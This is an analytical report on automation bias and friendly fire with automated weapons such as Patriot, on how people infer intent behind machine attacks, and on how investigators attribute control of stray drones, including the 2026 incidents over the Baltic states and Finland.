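An operator can still abort a Patriot missile in flight. An army board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, saying there had been enough evidence to stop the attack after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and points out that the crews did what the army had trained them to do. Bode and Watts say Patriot operators have only a few seconds to use their veto, which also makes the reprimand look harsh.

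### What the reviews found

Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in the war, including those against the two aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, apparently by including one on 25 March in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot then destroyed the battery with a missile, but nobody died.

The official reviews of the Tornado case differ in emphasis. US Central Command, which ran the war, found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and within the rules. It attributed the misidentification to the aircraft's failed transponder, as *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British inquiry accepted that the crew had followed the rules but listed eight contributory factors, including the rules themselves, the crew's training and the routes planners had given returning aircraft. The broader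 list is more convincing because a failed transponder explains why the Tornado looked unfamiliar but not why the system and its crew treated an unfamiliar aircraft as a missile.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the friend-or-foe equipment had worked poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it. It also noted that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That would make sense during a heavy missile attack, but the task force wanted operators to have more control.

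Researchers at the Army Research Laboratory began by studying operators' alertness. But according to Bode and Watts, the researchers concluded that the developers had automated tasks without enough thought for the people who would supervise them, and that the army had a "blind faith in technology". Hawley, who led this work, had warned of the same problems in an unpublished paper in 1992. The army has since added more checks before a launch, and it now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that training was not much longer than before and that similar mistakes still happened when tests departed from the script.

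### Where such accidents begin

Two older theories try to explain accidents like these. According to normal accidents theory, small faults in a complex system with many closely connected parts will sometimes combine in ways that nobody foresaw and spread too fast to stop. Researchers who study "high reliability organizations" put more weight on organizational culture. Nuclear submarine crews, for example, run dangerous equipment with few accidents, which these researchers attribute to habits such as deferring to experienced people and learning from failures.

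Ding, a political scientist, argues that both theories start too late because they focus on weapons already in service. By then, officials and contractors have made most of the decisions that affect safety. Ding cites a study of military aviation mishaps that places 70 to 90 percent of those decisions in the earliest stage, when developers work out the concept.

Ding's main target is "waterfall" development, in which a contractor writes the requirements, then designs, builds, tests and delivers the software in a fixed order. The people who will operate it try it near the end, when changes are expensive. In Ding's account, this causes accidents in three ways:

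- Controls are awkward to use. Hawley told Ding that an insect could change the settings on an early Patriot control panel by landing on it. The army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.
- Developers miss weaknesses that experienced operators would have noticed.
- Testers find weaknesses, but too late for anyone to fix them cheaply.

Patriot's worst failure of the 1991 war is good evidence for this. A Scud it failed to intercept hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The cause was a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the system's computer ran. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they assumed no crew would run the computer that long without restarting it. Closer contact with crews could have shown them otherwise.

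The argument also fits the Tornado case quite well. Operational testing had shown that Patriot might mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operators' training. The argument fits the F/A-18 case less well. Ding accepts that the ghost track looks like a normal accident, and the standby procedure was a wartime improvisation that developers could hardly have tested years earlier. The design still mattered. Hawley describes automatic mode as almost all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator could influence what happened next.

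Ding doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, because they would have had just as little time and information. The British inquiry gives some reason to disagree. It found that a short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and that training had focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. A crew that had practiced recognizing false alarms might have held its fire for a few more seconds.

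For contrast, Ding describes the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, when a US Air Force software team called Kessel Run repaired its overloaded flight-planning tool within 12 hours, using feedback from the people planning the flights. This shows how much close contact with users can speed up repairs, but the example comes from a single 17-day operation and involves a planning tool rather than a weapon. Ding acknowledges that continuous changes may be unsuitable for systems such as nuclear command and control.

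### Measuring automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to measure how often people trust a machine too much, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Accidents don't show this, because nobody investigates the times when the machine was right.

Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each one belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, followed by ten test rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could not see the whole aircraft clearly. In most test rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether they described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, whether they said it had undergone extensive testing, and whether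 its advice was right.

The people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

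However, those figures count every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so they measure reliance on the machine rather than mistakes. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, which is barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Also, only 25 participants answered both of the survey's quiz questions about AI correctly, so there are few people at the top of the scale.

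Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin came closer to measuring mistakes in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026). In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

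| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed AI advice when it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this information hardly affected the civilians.

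Military education may be the reason, but the study cannot establish that. The cadets were better at the task, had more technical education and all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The model behind the third row of the table adjusts for practice scores and background in AI, but it cannot adjust for everything that leads someone to apply to West Point.

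Both experiments are weak evidence of how a crew behaves in combat. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes, so the study could not test what happens after hours of boredom. Nobody was in danger or had a commander giving orders. Participants also had no chance to make the opposite automation error, overlooking a threat because the machine gives no alert.

Another reason to think the experiments understate the problem is that the AI's advice was wrong about half the time, while a weapon in service is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate. They also warn that an army can instruct soldiers, through its procedures, to trust software more than it deserves, however good the soldiers' own judgement. The army had given Patriot crews roughly that kind of instruction.

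### Distrust of a machine that is right

A crew can also reject correct information. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes reported that Iran Air Flight 655 was descending, though their combat system correctly showed it climbing. In *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind*, Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) imagine a similar mistake. A destroyer's automated defences assess an approaching aircraft as harmless, but the captain believes it is about to attack and opens fire on what turns out to be an allied fighter.

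Distrust can spread through a whole organization. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the US Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to get permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had launched another, the new rule might have led to more deaths than the two shootdowns did.

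The figures in the last row of the table probably overstate how common this kind of distrust is, though Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds between them and received AI advice in about 44 percent of their rounds, which comes to roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The study's total is 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues also caution that keeping an answer may show confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

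### Why crews rarely suspect a takeover

In another scenario from Walker-Munro and Assaad, a platoon is on patrol in a foreign country with an armed robot that works with one of the soldiers. The enemy has hacked the robot's software without the platoon knowing. The robot suddenly issues false threat warnings, and the soldier who works with it opens fire and kills a member of the platoon.

The scenario is part of a discussion of legal blame and is not evidence of how soldiers behave, but it helps show why a takeover would be one of the last things to occur to them. The hackers don't need to fire the robot's gun, because the soldier does the shooting. The false warning also comes in the same form as a real one, through equipment the platoon relies on.

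Suppose the robot has given 100 warnings on earlier patrols. Ninety were real, and ten came from animals or shadows. A soldier who sees a new warning will reasonably estimate a 90 percent chance of an enemy. If the warning is real, waiting could get somebody killed. The soldier's estimate leaves out the possibility of a takeover, because one has never happened before.

The 90 percent figure applies only to the robot before the enemy hacked it, so the soldier can't use it to judge whether the next warning is true. The soldier might notice several false warnings in a row, but a broken sensor would produce the same pattern and is a more familiar problem. To find out in time whether a warning is true, the soldier would need evidence from outside the robot, such as another soldier's view of the target or a quick radio check on where everyone in the platoon is.

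## Why people in danger assume a machine is following orders

People outside a weapon's crew, such as the six soldiers in the ditch, have no display to check and no record of the commands. When the soldiers' leader asks headquarters who gave the order, he or she is assuming that somebody did. That assumption is often correct, and people make it for both good and bad reasons.

### Seeing a plan behind the attack

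The American political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1968 that governments tend to see one another as more centralized, disciplined and coordinated than they are. Officials seldom know how a foreign government reaches its decisions. They see what it does and look for a purpose behind it, even though they know that bargaining, misunderstandings and disobedient subordinates shape much of what their own government does.

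One of Jervis's examples is a dispute over Samoa in the late 1880s. Washington and Berlin were trying to settle it, but their representatives there behaved provocatively. Each government tended to assume that its own people were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy, so each grew more suspicious. A drone that has lost its control link could cause the same confusion without anybody disobeying orders.

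Jervis also drew on George Quester's research on bombing in the Second World War. For the first 18 months, Germany and to a lesser extent Britain wanted to limit what they bombed. Both overestimated how accurately they could bomb, so neither realized what its raids had done. The people bombed could judge intent only by the damage, and Jervis thought that people who suffer harm tend to believe it was intended.

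Jervis called these ideas hypotheses and supported them with historical episodes rather than a systematic count of cases, so his evidence doesn't show how often governments make this mistake. His hypotheses also concern officials who have time to think. A patrol under fire has much less, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett's work helps explain what people do then.

### Treating the machine as an agent

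*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict what a chess computer will do. From the physical stance, a person predicts its moves from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. From the design stance, a person predicts them from its program, assuming that nothing has broken. Both are hopeless for someone playing against a good chess computer, so the player adopts the intentional stance. The player treats the computer as a rational agent, works out what it ought to do given its goals and information, and expects that move.

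Soldiers sheltering in a ditch from an armed robot cannot see whether one of its pins has sheared, and they don't know its firing rules. But if they treat the robot as something that is trying to hit them, they can predict that it will shoot at anyone who stands up. That prediction may keep them alive even if a faulty sensor is making the robot fire.

The method cannot predict a malfunction, which is predictable only from the physical stance. Dennett adds that when somebody behaves unexpectedly, observers first revise their ideas about what that person knows or wants, and only later question whether the person is rational. If the robot turned away from the soldiers and fired into an empty field, they might decide that it had detected somebody there, or that its operator wanted to frighten them. They could explain a good deal of erratic shooting this way before they considered a fault.

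Dennett (1981) says in *True Believers* that people use the intentional stance so habitually that they hardly notice it. An electrician who was explaining to Dennett how to protect a water pump said that lightning always "wants" to find the best way to ground. The advice didn't depend on lightning having desires. In the same way, a soldier can usefully think of a robot as wanting to kill the patrol. The mistake comes when the soldier infers from the robot's apparent purpose that a commander gave it that purpose, an inference Dennett's account doesn't require.

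### The intentionality bias

Psychologists have tested whether people tend to explain behaviour as intentional, which they call the intentionality bias. In *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024) showed people videos of a finger going down on a key. They told participants that sometimes the person pressed the key and sometimes a mechanism under the key pulled the finger down, but the mechanism pulled it down in every video. The 42 participants in the laboratory judged the movement intentional in 62.5 percent of trials, and the 323 online participants did so in 61 percent.

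In 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that people automatically see behaviour as deliberate and need slower, more effortful thought to see it as an accident. People in a hurry should therefore see more intent, and in Rosset's experiment they did. Another study found the same for drunk participants. Eisenkoeck and colleagues tested the explanation by having people hold up to six digits in memory while they judged the videos, but the memory task made no significant difference.

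This result weakens Rosset's explanation, but we can infer little from it about people under fire, because participants in these experiments pressed keys and were in no danger. Eisenkoeck and colleagues suggest that time pressure may have worked by making people anxious rather than by taking up their capacity to think. A patrol under attack is both hurried and frightened, so either effect could apply.

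The finger experiments also don't prove that people reason badly. The researchers told participants that both kinds of movement would occur, but apparently not how often. In ordinary life, people nearly always press keys on purpose. Participants who relied on that experience would answer "intentional" more than half the time, and outside the laboratory they would usually be right.

The way people describe an action also affects whether it seems intentional. *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action* (Monroe, Reeder and James, 2015) reports five studies in which people saw simple, concrete behaviour as intentional whatever they were told about the actor's state of mind. This did not hold for more abstract descriptions of behaviour. If the finding carries over to machines, "the robot shot at us" would sound deliberate almost automatically, while "the army is punishing our unit"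 would leave more room for doubt. Soldiers taking cover are more likely to think in concrete terms, as in the first description.

### Markings, uniforms and launch sites

Visible signs of who owns a machine make people too ready to believe that someone ordered its attack. A robot carries the same emblem whether a commander ordered the attack or a short circuit caused it. A drone that took off from an enemy airfield may have lost its control link before it attacked. Uniformed soldiers beside a launcher show which army had the weapon at launch, but not what happened to it afterwards.

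These clues are still some evidence. A confirmed launch site makes it less likely that a third country built a copy of the drone to start a quarrel, but it doesn't rule out that someone took control of the drone in flight.

Jervis noticed that people often treat evidence as proof of their own theory when it fits other theories equally well. Before Germany attacked Norway in 1940, the British and Norwegians detected German ships moving towards the Norwegian coast. They expected the ships to try to break through the British blockade into the Atlantic. The ships' early course fit both a breakout and an invasion, but both countries took it as confirmation of the breakout they expected.

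The word used for a machine can also affect how people judge it. *Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) reports a study in which 145 people read short accounts of accidents in settings such as factories and hospitals. The accounts were identical except that some called the equipment an "autonomous robot" and others called it a "machine". Participants rated the robots about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale for agency, which covers abilities such as self-control and planning. They also blamed the robots about 0.3 points more. A second study with 143 people gave much the same result.

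That effect is small, and a label in a written story only roughly represents an emblem on a real weapon. Dawtry and Callan also cite earlier research that may be more relevant here, which found that people attributed more agency to robots that behaved unpredictably. If that finding applies to weapons, jerky movements that suggest a malfunction could also make bystanders more likely to attribute agency to them.

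### Whom people blame

Research on blame can also show whether people look past a machine to the humans behind it. In Dawtry and Callan's third study, 282 people read about an armed humanoid robot. Some read that it had advanced sensors and more independence, and others that it had simpler equipment. In the story, an officer ordered an operator to use the robot in a raid on a terrorist's compound. The robot fired its machine gun, in circumstances the story left unclear, and a girl later died of her wounds.

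| Average blame, from 1 to 7 | Less sophisticated robot | More sophisticated robot |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2.95 | 3.53 |
| Commanding officer | 5.03 | 5.02 |
| Operator | 4.90 | 4.73 |

Participants blamed the sophisticated robot more, but they didn't blame the officer or the operator significantly less. If the public reacts the same way, a government should not expect to excuse its commanders by saying "the machine did it by itself."

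*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) examines cases in which a person and a machine act independently and both contribute to the harm. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, used stories about automated driving, medicine and military decisions. In the first two studies, participants gave more blame to whichever agent had broken a norm, and the size of this effect did not differ between humans and machines. The third study found a partial trade-off, in which participants blamed one agent less when they blamed the other more, regardless of which was the machine. The paper concludes that people hold machines they see as autonomous to the same moral standards as humans.

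Dawtry and Callan's participants blamed the humans far more than the robot, which seems to conflict with this. The results probably differ because the humans and machines in Meier and colleagues' stories acted independently, while the officer and operator in Dawtry and Callan's story of a raid were in charge of the robot. Most weapons have somebody in charge, so the raid is the closer comparison.

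Other research has produced mixed results. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed soldiers less when they handed their duties to robots. As the humans became less involved, blame moved towards the manufacturer and its executives. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) had a human and an AI swap roles so that each made the same decision. Its results fit earlier evidence that people blame a system less than a person for the same choice. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews similarly mixed findings on automated cars. In one study, the automated member of a driving team got less blame when both drivers made mistakes, but in another, automated drivers got more blame in every situation.

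All these participants had a great advantage over people under attack, because the stories told them who had done what. Meier and colleagues' participants could therefore base blame on who had broken a norm. The patrol has to guess what caused the attack, and the accuracy of its guess depends on how common each cause is.

### When the assumption is reasonable

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising a belief in light of new evidence. It requires a prior, which is the probability a person assigns to an explanation before seeing the evidence, and the probability of seeing that evidence if the explanation is true.

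Suppose an observer considers only three explanations for an attack and gives "ordered" a prior of 0.95, "malfunction" 0.04 and "takeover" 0.01. The machine then makes a strike that looks pointless, such as hitting an empty barn. Ordered strikes usually have some visible purpose, so the observer gives a pointless one a probability of 0.05 if somebody ordered the attack, and 0.5 under each of the other explanations. These numbers are invented. The new probability of an order is:

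(0.05 × 0.95) ÷ (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.01) = 0.0475 ÷ 0.0725, or about 66 percent.

What the observer saw is ten times more likely if the machine has malfunctioned or been taken over than if it is following an order, but an order is still the best explanation. Imagining 10,000 attacks makes the reason easier to see.

| Explanation | All attacks | First strike looks pointless | Second strike looks pointless too |
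|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 9,500 | 475 | 24 |
| Malfunction | 400 | 200 | 100 |
| Takeover | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Share that somebody ordered | 95% | 66% | 16% |

Ordered attacks are so common that even the rare pointless ones outnumber all the pointless strikes from other causes. After a second pointless strike, if it is independent of the first, the probability of an order falls to about 16 percent and malfunction becomes the most likely explanation, at 67 percent. An observer who still insisted on an order would be making a mistake.

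The fall to 16 percent depends heavily on the two strikes being independent, and strikes by the same machine seldom are. Perhaps the barn hides an ammunition store that the observer doesn't know about. A commander who ordered one strike for that reason would probably order another. Faults tend to persist too. Suppose that after one apparently pointless strike, the chance of another is 80 percent if somebody ordered the attack and 90 percent if nobody did. The second strike then lowers the probability of an order only from 66 to 63 percent. Strikes by different machines may not be independent either, since the machines could share a commander, a software fault or a jammer.

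Observers may also misjudge which strikes are pointless. The parents outside the school in Minab could see no military purpose in the missile strike, though the missile was apparently following its orders. If 20 percent of ordered strikes look pointless from the ground, rather than 5 percent, the probability that the machine is following orders is still 88 percent after one such strike and 75 percent after two independent ones.

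The prior should also change with the place. Near a front line, where both sides send out attack drones every day, 95 percent could be too low. It would be much too high in Estonia, which is at peace and where stray Ukrainian drones have crossed the border dozens of times. But people carry assumptions from one setting to another. Jervis argued that recent, dramatic events in which people were personally involved influence their interpretation of new ones especially strongly. Somebody who has survived a deliberate drone attack will probably assume that the next stray drone is also attacking deliberately.

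### What to do before anyone knows

People in danger often don't need to know why a machine is attacking before they act. If a robot fires on a patrol, taking cover protects the patrol and disabling the robot stops the shooting, whether the robot was ordered to fire, malfunctioned or was hacked. Assuming it was ordered to fire does no harm when people would act the same way if they knew the real cause.

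Shooting down a machine takes more care than hiding from it, because the shooter has to be right about what it is. In 2003, a Patriot crew killed two British airmen after mistaking their aircraft for a missile. But if a machine is plainly uncrewed and attacking, the people under it can shoot it down before they know who sent it.

Unlike taking cover, retaliation makes sense only if the government it targets chose to attack, and it can usually wait for more evidence. After one pointless strike in the example, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody on the other side ordered anything.

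Jervis made the related point that officials see other states as more hostile than they are, but that it may not always be wise to correct for this. They have to weigh the likelihood and harm of a needless quarrel against those of trusting an enemy. At the same level of belief, this comparison can justify a cautious action and rule out an aggressive one. For example, being 66 percent sure that a machine was ordered to attack is ample reason for a soldier to dive into a ditch, but a poor reason for a government to bomb an airfield.

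### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The United States said it was an accident, but Iran's leaders treated it as deliberate aggression. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to go to the front and fight America. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, uses the case to argue that people easily mistake the errors of automated weapons for hostile acts, and notes that Iranian leaders still bring it up decades later.

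The case fits that argument only partly. The Forge writes that the ship's automated Aegis system wrongly identified the airliner as an attacking fighter. But the system correctly showed the aircraft climbing when the crew thought it was not, and a person gave the order to fire. So Iranians who believed an American officer had ordered the attack were right. The dispute was over what the officer thought the target was, and whether the attack reflected a decision in Washington.

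In Tehran, an honest mistake must have seemed hard to believe. Dennett observes that people are very reluctant to accept that someone failed to notice what was in front of them. If a man watches someone load a gun and later claims he didn't know it was loaded, people won't believe him. Similarly, the better a warship's radar is, the less plausible it sounds that the crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. Khomeini's words are weaker evidence of what Iran's leaders privately believed, since a wartime leader has reasons to call an attack deliberate whether or not he believes it was.

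An observer today has more precedents for such a mistake. Bode and Watts examine the case alongside two later airliner shootdowns, those of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran in 2020. Iran's own forces shot down Flight 752, and Iran blamed human error.

### Tower 22

People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a hostile machine is working for their own side. Early reports suggested that this had happened at Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, where a drone killed three soldiers on 28 January 2024. The next day, two anonymous US officials told the Associated Press that the base might have mistaken the drone for an American one returning at the same time. As a result, nobody had tried to shoot it down, according to Baldor and Madhani (2024), in *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for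 friendly*.

Within about a week, The Washington Post reported a different initial assessment, that US forces had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew low. The base also had no weapon that could shoot down drones, only electronic equipment to disable or divert them.

The Army's later investigation supports neither account fully. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a copy and reconstructed the last 90 minutes:

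1. Just after 4:00, the base received a report that local militias had discussed a drone attack on social media. The second-in-command told the watch team to stay vigilant.
2. At 5:30, the team was watching an American drone finish a surveillance flight.
3. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on the radar screen, approaching from the south. The team and its main camera were still following the American drone as it came in to land.
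4. At 5:35, the attack drone hit the living quarters.

So the radar did pick up something, which counts against the idea that the drone arrived undetected. The investigators blamed the team for failing to assess the object at all, and did not conclude that the team had identified it as the returning American drone. Team members said they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or thought too distant to matter. Some said that watching the American drone land might have distracted them. That drone probably contributed to the deaths by drawing the team's attention, not by being confused with the attacking drone. The Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report, so a fuller account could still change this conclusion.

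According to The Washington Post, the militants may have programmed their drone to arrive when an American one was landing, because the base had a limited view of incoming threats then.

The investigators thought the deaths were probably preventable, mainly because nobody used the four minutes of warning to order people into shelter. The night crew, led by an enlisted soldier, was tired and did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions. They could have given the order without knowing whose drone it was, or even that it was a drone. A false alarm would have woken about 350 people. But if the base had sounded the alarm for every bird, people would soon have stopped taking shelter. Its radars did not distinguish drones from other objects, and Army Central, the regional headquarters, had turned down a request for a better radar.

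## Working out who was in control

The US Army could reconstruct the last 90 minutes at Tower 22 because it had radar recordings and could question its own soldiers. A government usually knows much less about a foreign drone that has crossed its border. It may have a few minutes of radar data, some burnt wreckage and a statement from the country that launched the drone.

Wreckage is often enough to identify the owner, because engines, serial numbers and pieces of airframe can survive an explosion. Establishing who controlled the machine is harder, because the radio signals are gone and the computer memory may have burned. Intent is harder still to establish, because the people who know it are usually in another country and may have reasons to lie.

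### What each kind of evidence can settle

| Evidence | Whose machine it was | Who or what controlled it | What they intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar track | Seldom | Hints, from turns and changes of speed | Hints |
| Wreckage | Usually | Sometimes, if a broken part explains the movement | Whether it carried explosives |
| Antennas and radios | Sometimes | Whether an operator could have reached it | Nothing |
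| Stored software and logs | Usually | Often the best evidence | The programmed route and target |
| Signals intelligence | Often | Often | Sometimes, if it includes the order |
| The owner's statement | Yes, if the owner admits it | Only with other support | Only with other support |

Radar locates an object repeatedly, which gives its speed and course. But radar works along a nearly straight line, so the curve of the earth hides low aircraft. Over flat ground, the greatest range in kilometres is about

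4.1 × (√h + √H)

where h is the height of the radar antenna and H is the height of the drone, both in metres. With an antenna 25 metres up, the range is about 144 kilometres for a drone at 900 metres but only 41 kilometres for one at 25 metres. At 50 metres per second, the low drone covers that distance in about 14 minutes. Hills and trees shorten the range further.

A drone's sensor track starts where the drone came into range, which may be far from the launch site, and it can end even if the drone has not crashed. In May 2026 Latvia's armed forces lost track of a drone and could not tell whether it had left the country or come down, because their equipment had recorded neither. The same month, a drone exploded in a Latvian lake although no sensor had detected its arrival, and Lithuanian residents found a drone in a field after military radar had missed it.

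Investigators who have the wreck can usually identify the model, which points to a particular army. This isn't proof, because armies capture and copy one another's drones. Individual parts can mislead too. In August 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence reported finding a computer made by the American company Nvidia in a new Russian cruise missile. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), markings dated the computer to March 2025, after Western countries had restricted such exports to Russia. The computer's American origin gave no clue to who would launch the missile. Wreckage can also reveal a fault, as the sheared pins did at Lohatla, though the crash itself may have broken the part.

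A machine controlled by radio needs an antenna and a receiver. If investigators find neither in a fairly complete wreck, nobody could have commanded it by radio. Finding both shows only that an operator could have sent commands. The control link may not have been working at the time, or an outsider may have been using it.

Radio monitoring can help establish who was in control. A drone that sends pictures to its pilot reveals its position to anyone with suitable receivers. Intercepted conversations may be the best evidence of intent, because they might include the order itself. Intelligence agencies rarely publish them, since that would reveal to the other side which channels to stop using, so outsiders have to rely on the agencies' accounts.

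Stored data can reveal a diversion that left no physical trace. In the earlier spoofing example, the drone's software calculated a wind that did not exist. If investigators recovered that calculation from the drone's memory, they could compare it with weather records. A wind that no weather station measured would be good evidence of a false satellite signal, though it would not identify the transmitter.

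Logs on the ground also matter. After the 2017 Reaper crash, the US Air Force also had the control station's recordings, so it could establish that the new emergency route never reached the aircraft. A foreign investigator with only the aircraft's memory would have found a valid route leading back into the mission area, and would naturally have concluded that somebody wanted the Reaper to fly it.

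An owner's statement is easiest to believe when it goes against the owner's interests. In March 2026 Ukraine apologized to Finland for a drone that came down there with an unexploded warhead. The admission was embarrassing, so there was little reason to doubt that the drone was Ukrainian. Ukraine also attributed the drone's course to Russian interference, but that claim needed separate evidence because it reduced Ukraine's own blame.

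### The drones over the Baltic states and Finland

The Finnish drone was one of many. In March 2026 Ukraine stepped up its long-range attacks on Ust-Luga and Primorsk, two Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland. On 23 March a Ukrainian drone crashed near a lake in southern Lithuania. Two days later one drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, about two kilometres from the Russian border, and another crashed in a village in south-eastern Latvia. On 29 March two came down in south-eastern Finland, where the air force identified one as an AN-196, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone.

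None of these crashes killed anyone, but the next serious one had political consequences. On 7 May two drones entered Latvia from Russia, and one exploded at an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres from the border, damaging four empty tanks. The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, criticized the late phone warnings, and the defence minister, Andris Sprūds, took responsibility for the failure to shoot the drones down. Sprūds resigned within days, and the government then fell.

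NATO aircraft soon began to shoot down such drones. A Romanian fighter destroyed one over Estonia on 19 May, and a French jet destroyed another near Rēzekne on 8 June. Searchers found possible fragments of the second drone about a week later, according to nra.lv's *Jaunākā informācija par Rēzeknes novadā notriekto dronu* (2026). Lrytas' *Latvijoje rastos numanomos numušto drono nuolaužos* (2026) reports that Latvia's armed forces were analysing the fragments while the State Security Service ran a criminal investigation.

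By September it was reasonable to expect any stray drone in the region to be Ukrainian. Shortly after midnight on 15 September, Italian jets shot down a drone over Lithuania. Daily Baltic's *Lithuanian military withholds conclusions after drone shot down* (2026) reports that the drone had probably come from Belarus and that the army declined to "rush to conclusions". Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Канал's *Дрон, який збили над Литвою, ніс на собі вибухівку* (2026) reports that the wreck contained an explosive device and that Italy thought the drone was probably Russian.

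The next day Lithuania's president, Gitanas Nausėda, said the drone was most likely a Russian one meant for Ukraine and pushed off course by Ukrainian electronic warfare, according to The Moscow Times' *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine* (2026). Lithuania supports Ukraine, so Nausėda had no obvious motive to blame Ukraine's defences, which makes his explanation more credible. But it was still provisional, and Lrytas' *Kaunas is the ongoing investigation into the downed drone* (2026) reported that the defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, asked people the same day to wait for the investigation's conclusions.

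If the president was right, the explosives on board were evidence of an intended attack on a country other than Lithuania. An investigator who knew only that a Russian drone had carried a bomb into Lithuania would have known whose drone it was but wrongly inferred that Russia meant to attack Lithuania.

### Identifying two drones in November

Latvia's army gave unusually specific reasons for its conclusions about two drones in early November. On the evening of 1 November it tracked a drone near the borders with Belarus and Russia and sent up an interceptor drone. The intruder crossed into Russia some minutes later, and people nearby heard an explosion. According to Nasz Dziennik's *Łotwa* (2026), the interceptor had destroyed itself so that it would not chase its target into Russia, but people could easily have taken the sound for the intruder's warhead.

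The army concluded without a wreck that the intruder was probably a Geran, a Russian long-range attack drone. InternetUA's *Порушення повітряного простору Латвії* (2026) reports that the army relied on surveillance data, the interceptor's sensors and consultations with Ukraine. Officials could not immediately tell whether the drone was armed, according to EconoTimes' *Latvia Says One Drone Was Likely Russian, Another Likely Ukrainian* (2026).

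Just after midnight on 3 November another drone crashed in eastern Latvia. Searchers were still looking for the wreck, but the army judged from the drone's appearance that it was probably Ukrainian. Drones from opposite sides of the war had probably entered the same part of Latvia within about 30 hours, so location alone would have been a poor guide to who owned them.

The direction of flight was no better as a guide to who was in control. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace on the night of 10 to 11 November, during Ukrainian strikes on Russia, and that people in all three Baltic countries received warnings to take shelter. One of the drones apparently entered Lithuania from Belarus, just as the probably Russian drone had in September.

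Although radar followed much of that drone's flight, Lithuanian officials could describe its route only in outline. Daily Baltic's *Drones trigger two air alerts in Lithuania as Latvia, Estonia warned* (2026) reports that it was believed to have crossed the border near Druskininkai in the south, had possibly entered Poland briefly, and then flew north through most of Lithuania. Fighter pilots found the drone but did not bring it down. Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) reports that they tried twice.

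On 27 November a drone briefly entered Latvia. Reuters' *Drone briefly violates Latvian airspace, Latvian armed forces say* (2026) describes it simply as unidentified.

### Why the Ukrainian drones strayed

For the drones that were Ukrainian, governments and commentators have offered four main explanations. Some of these can be true together.

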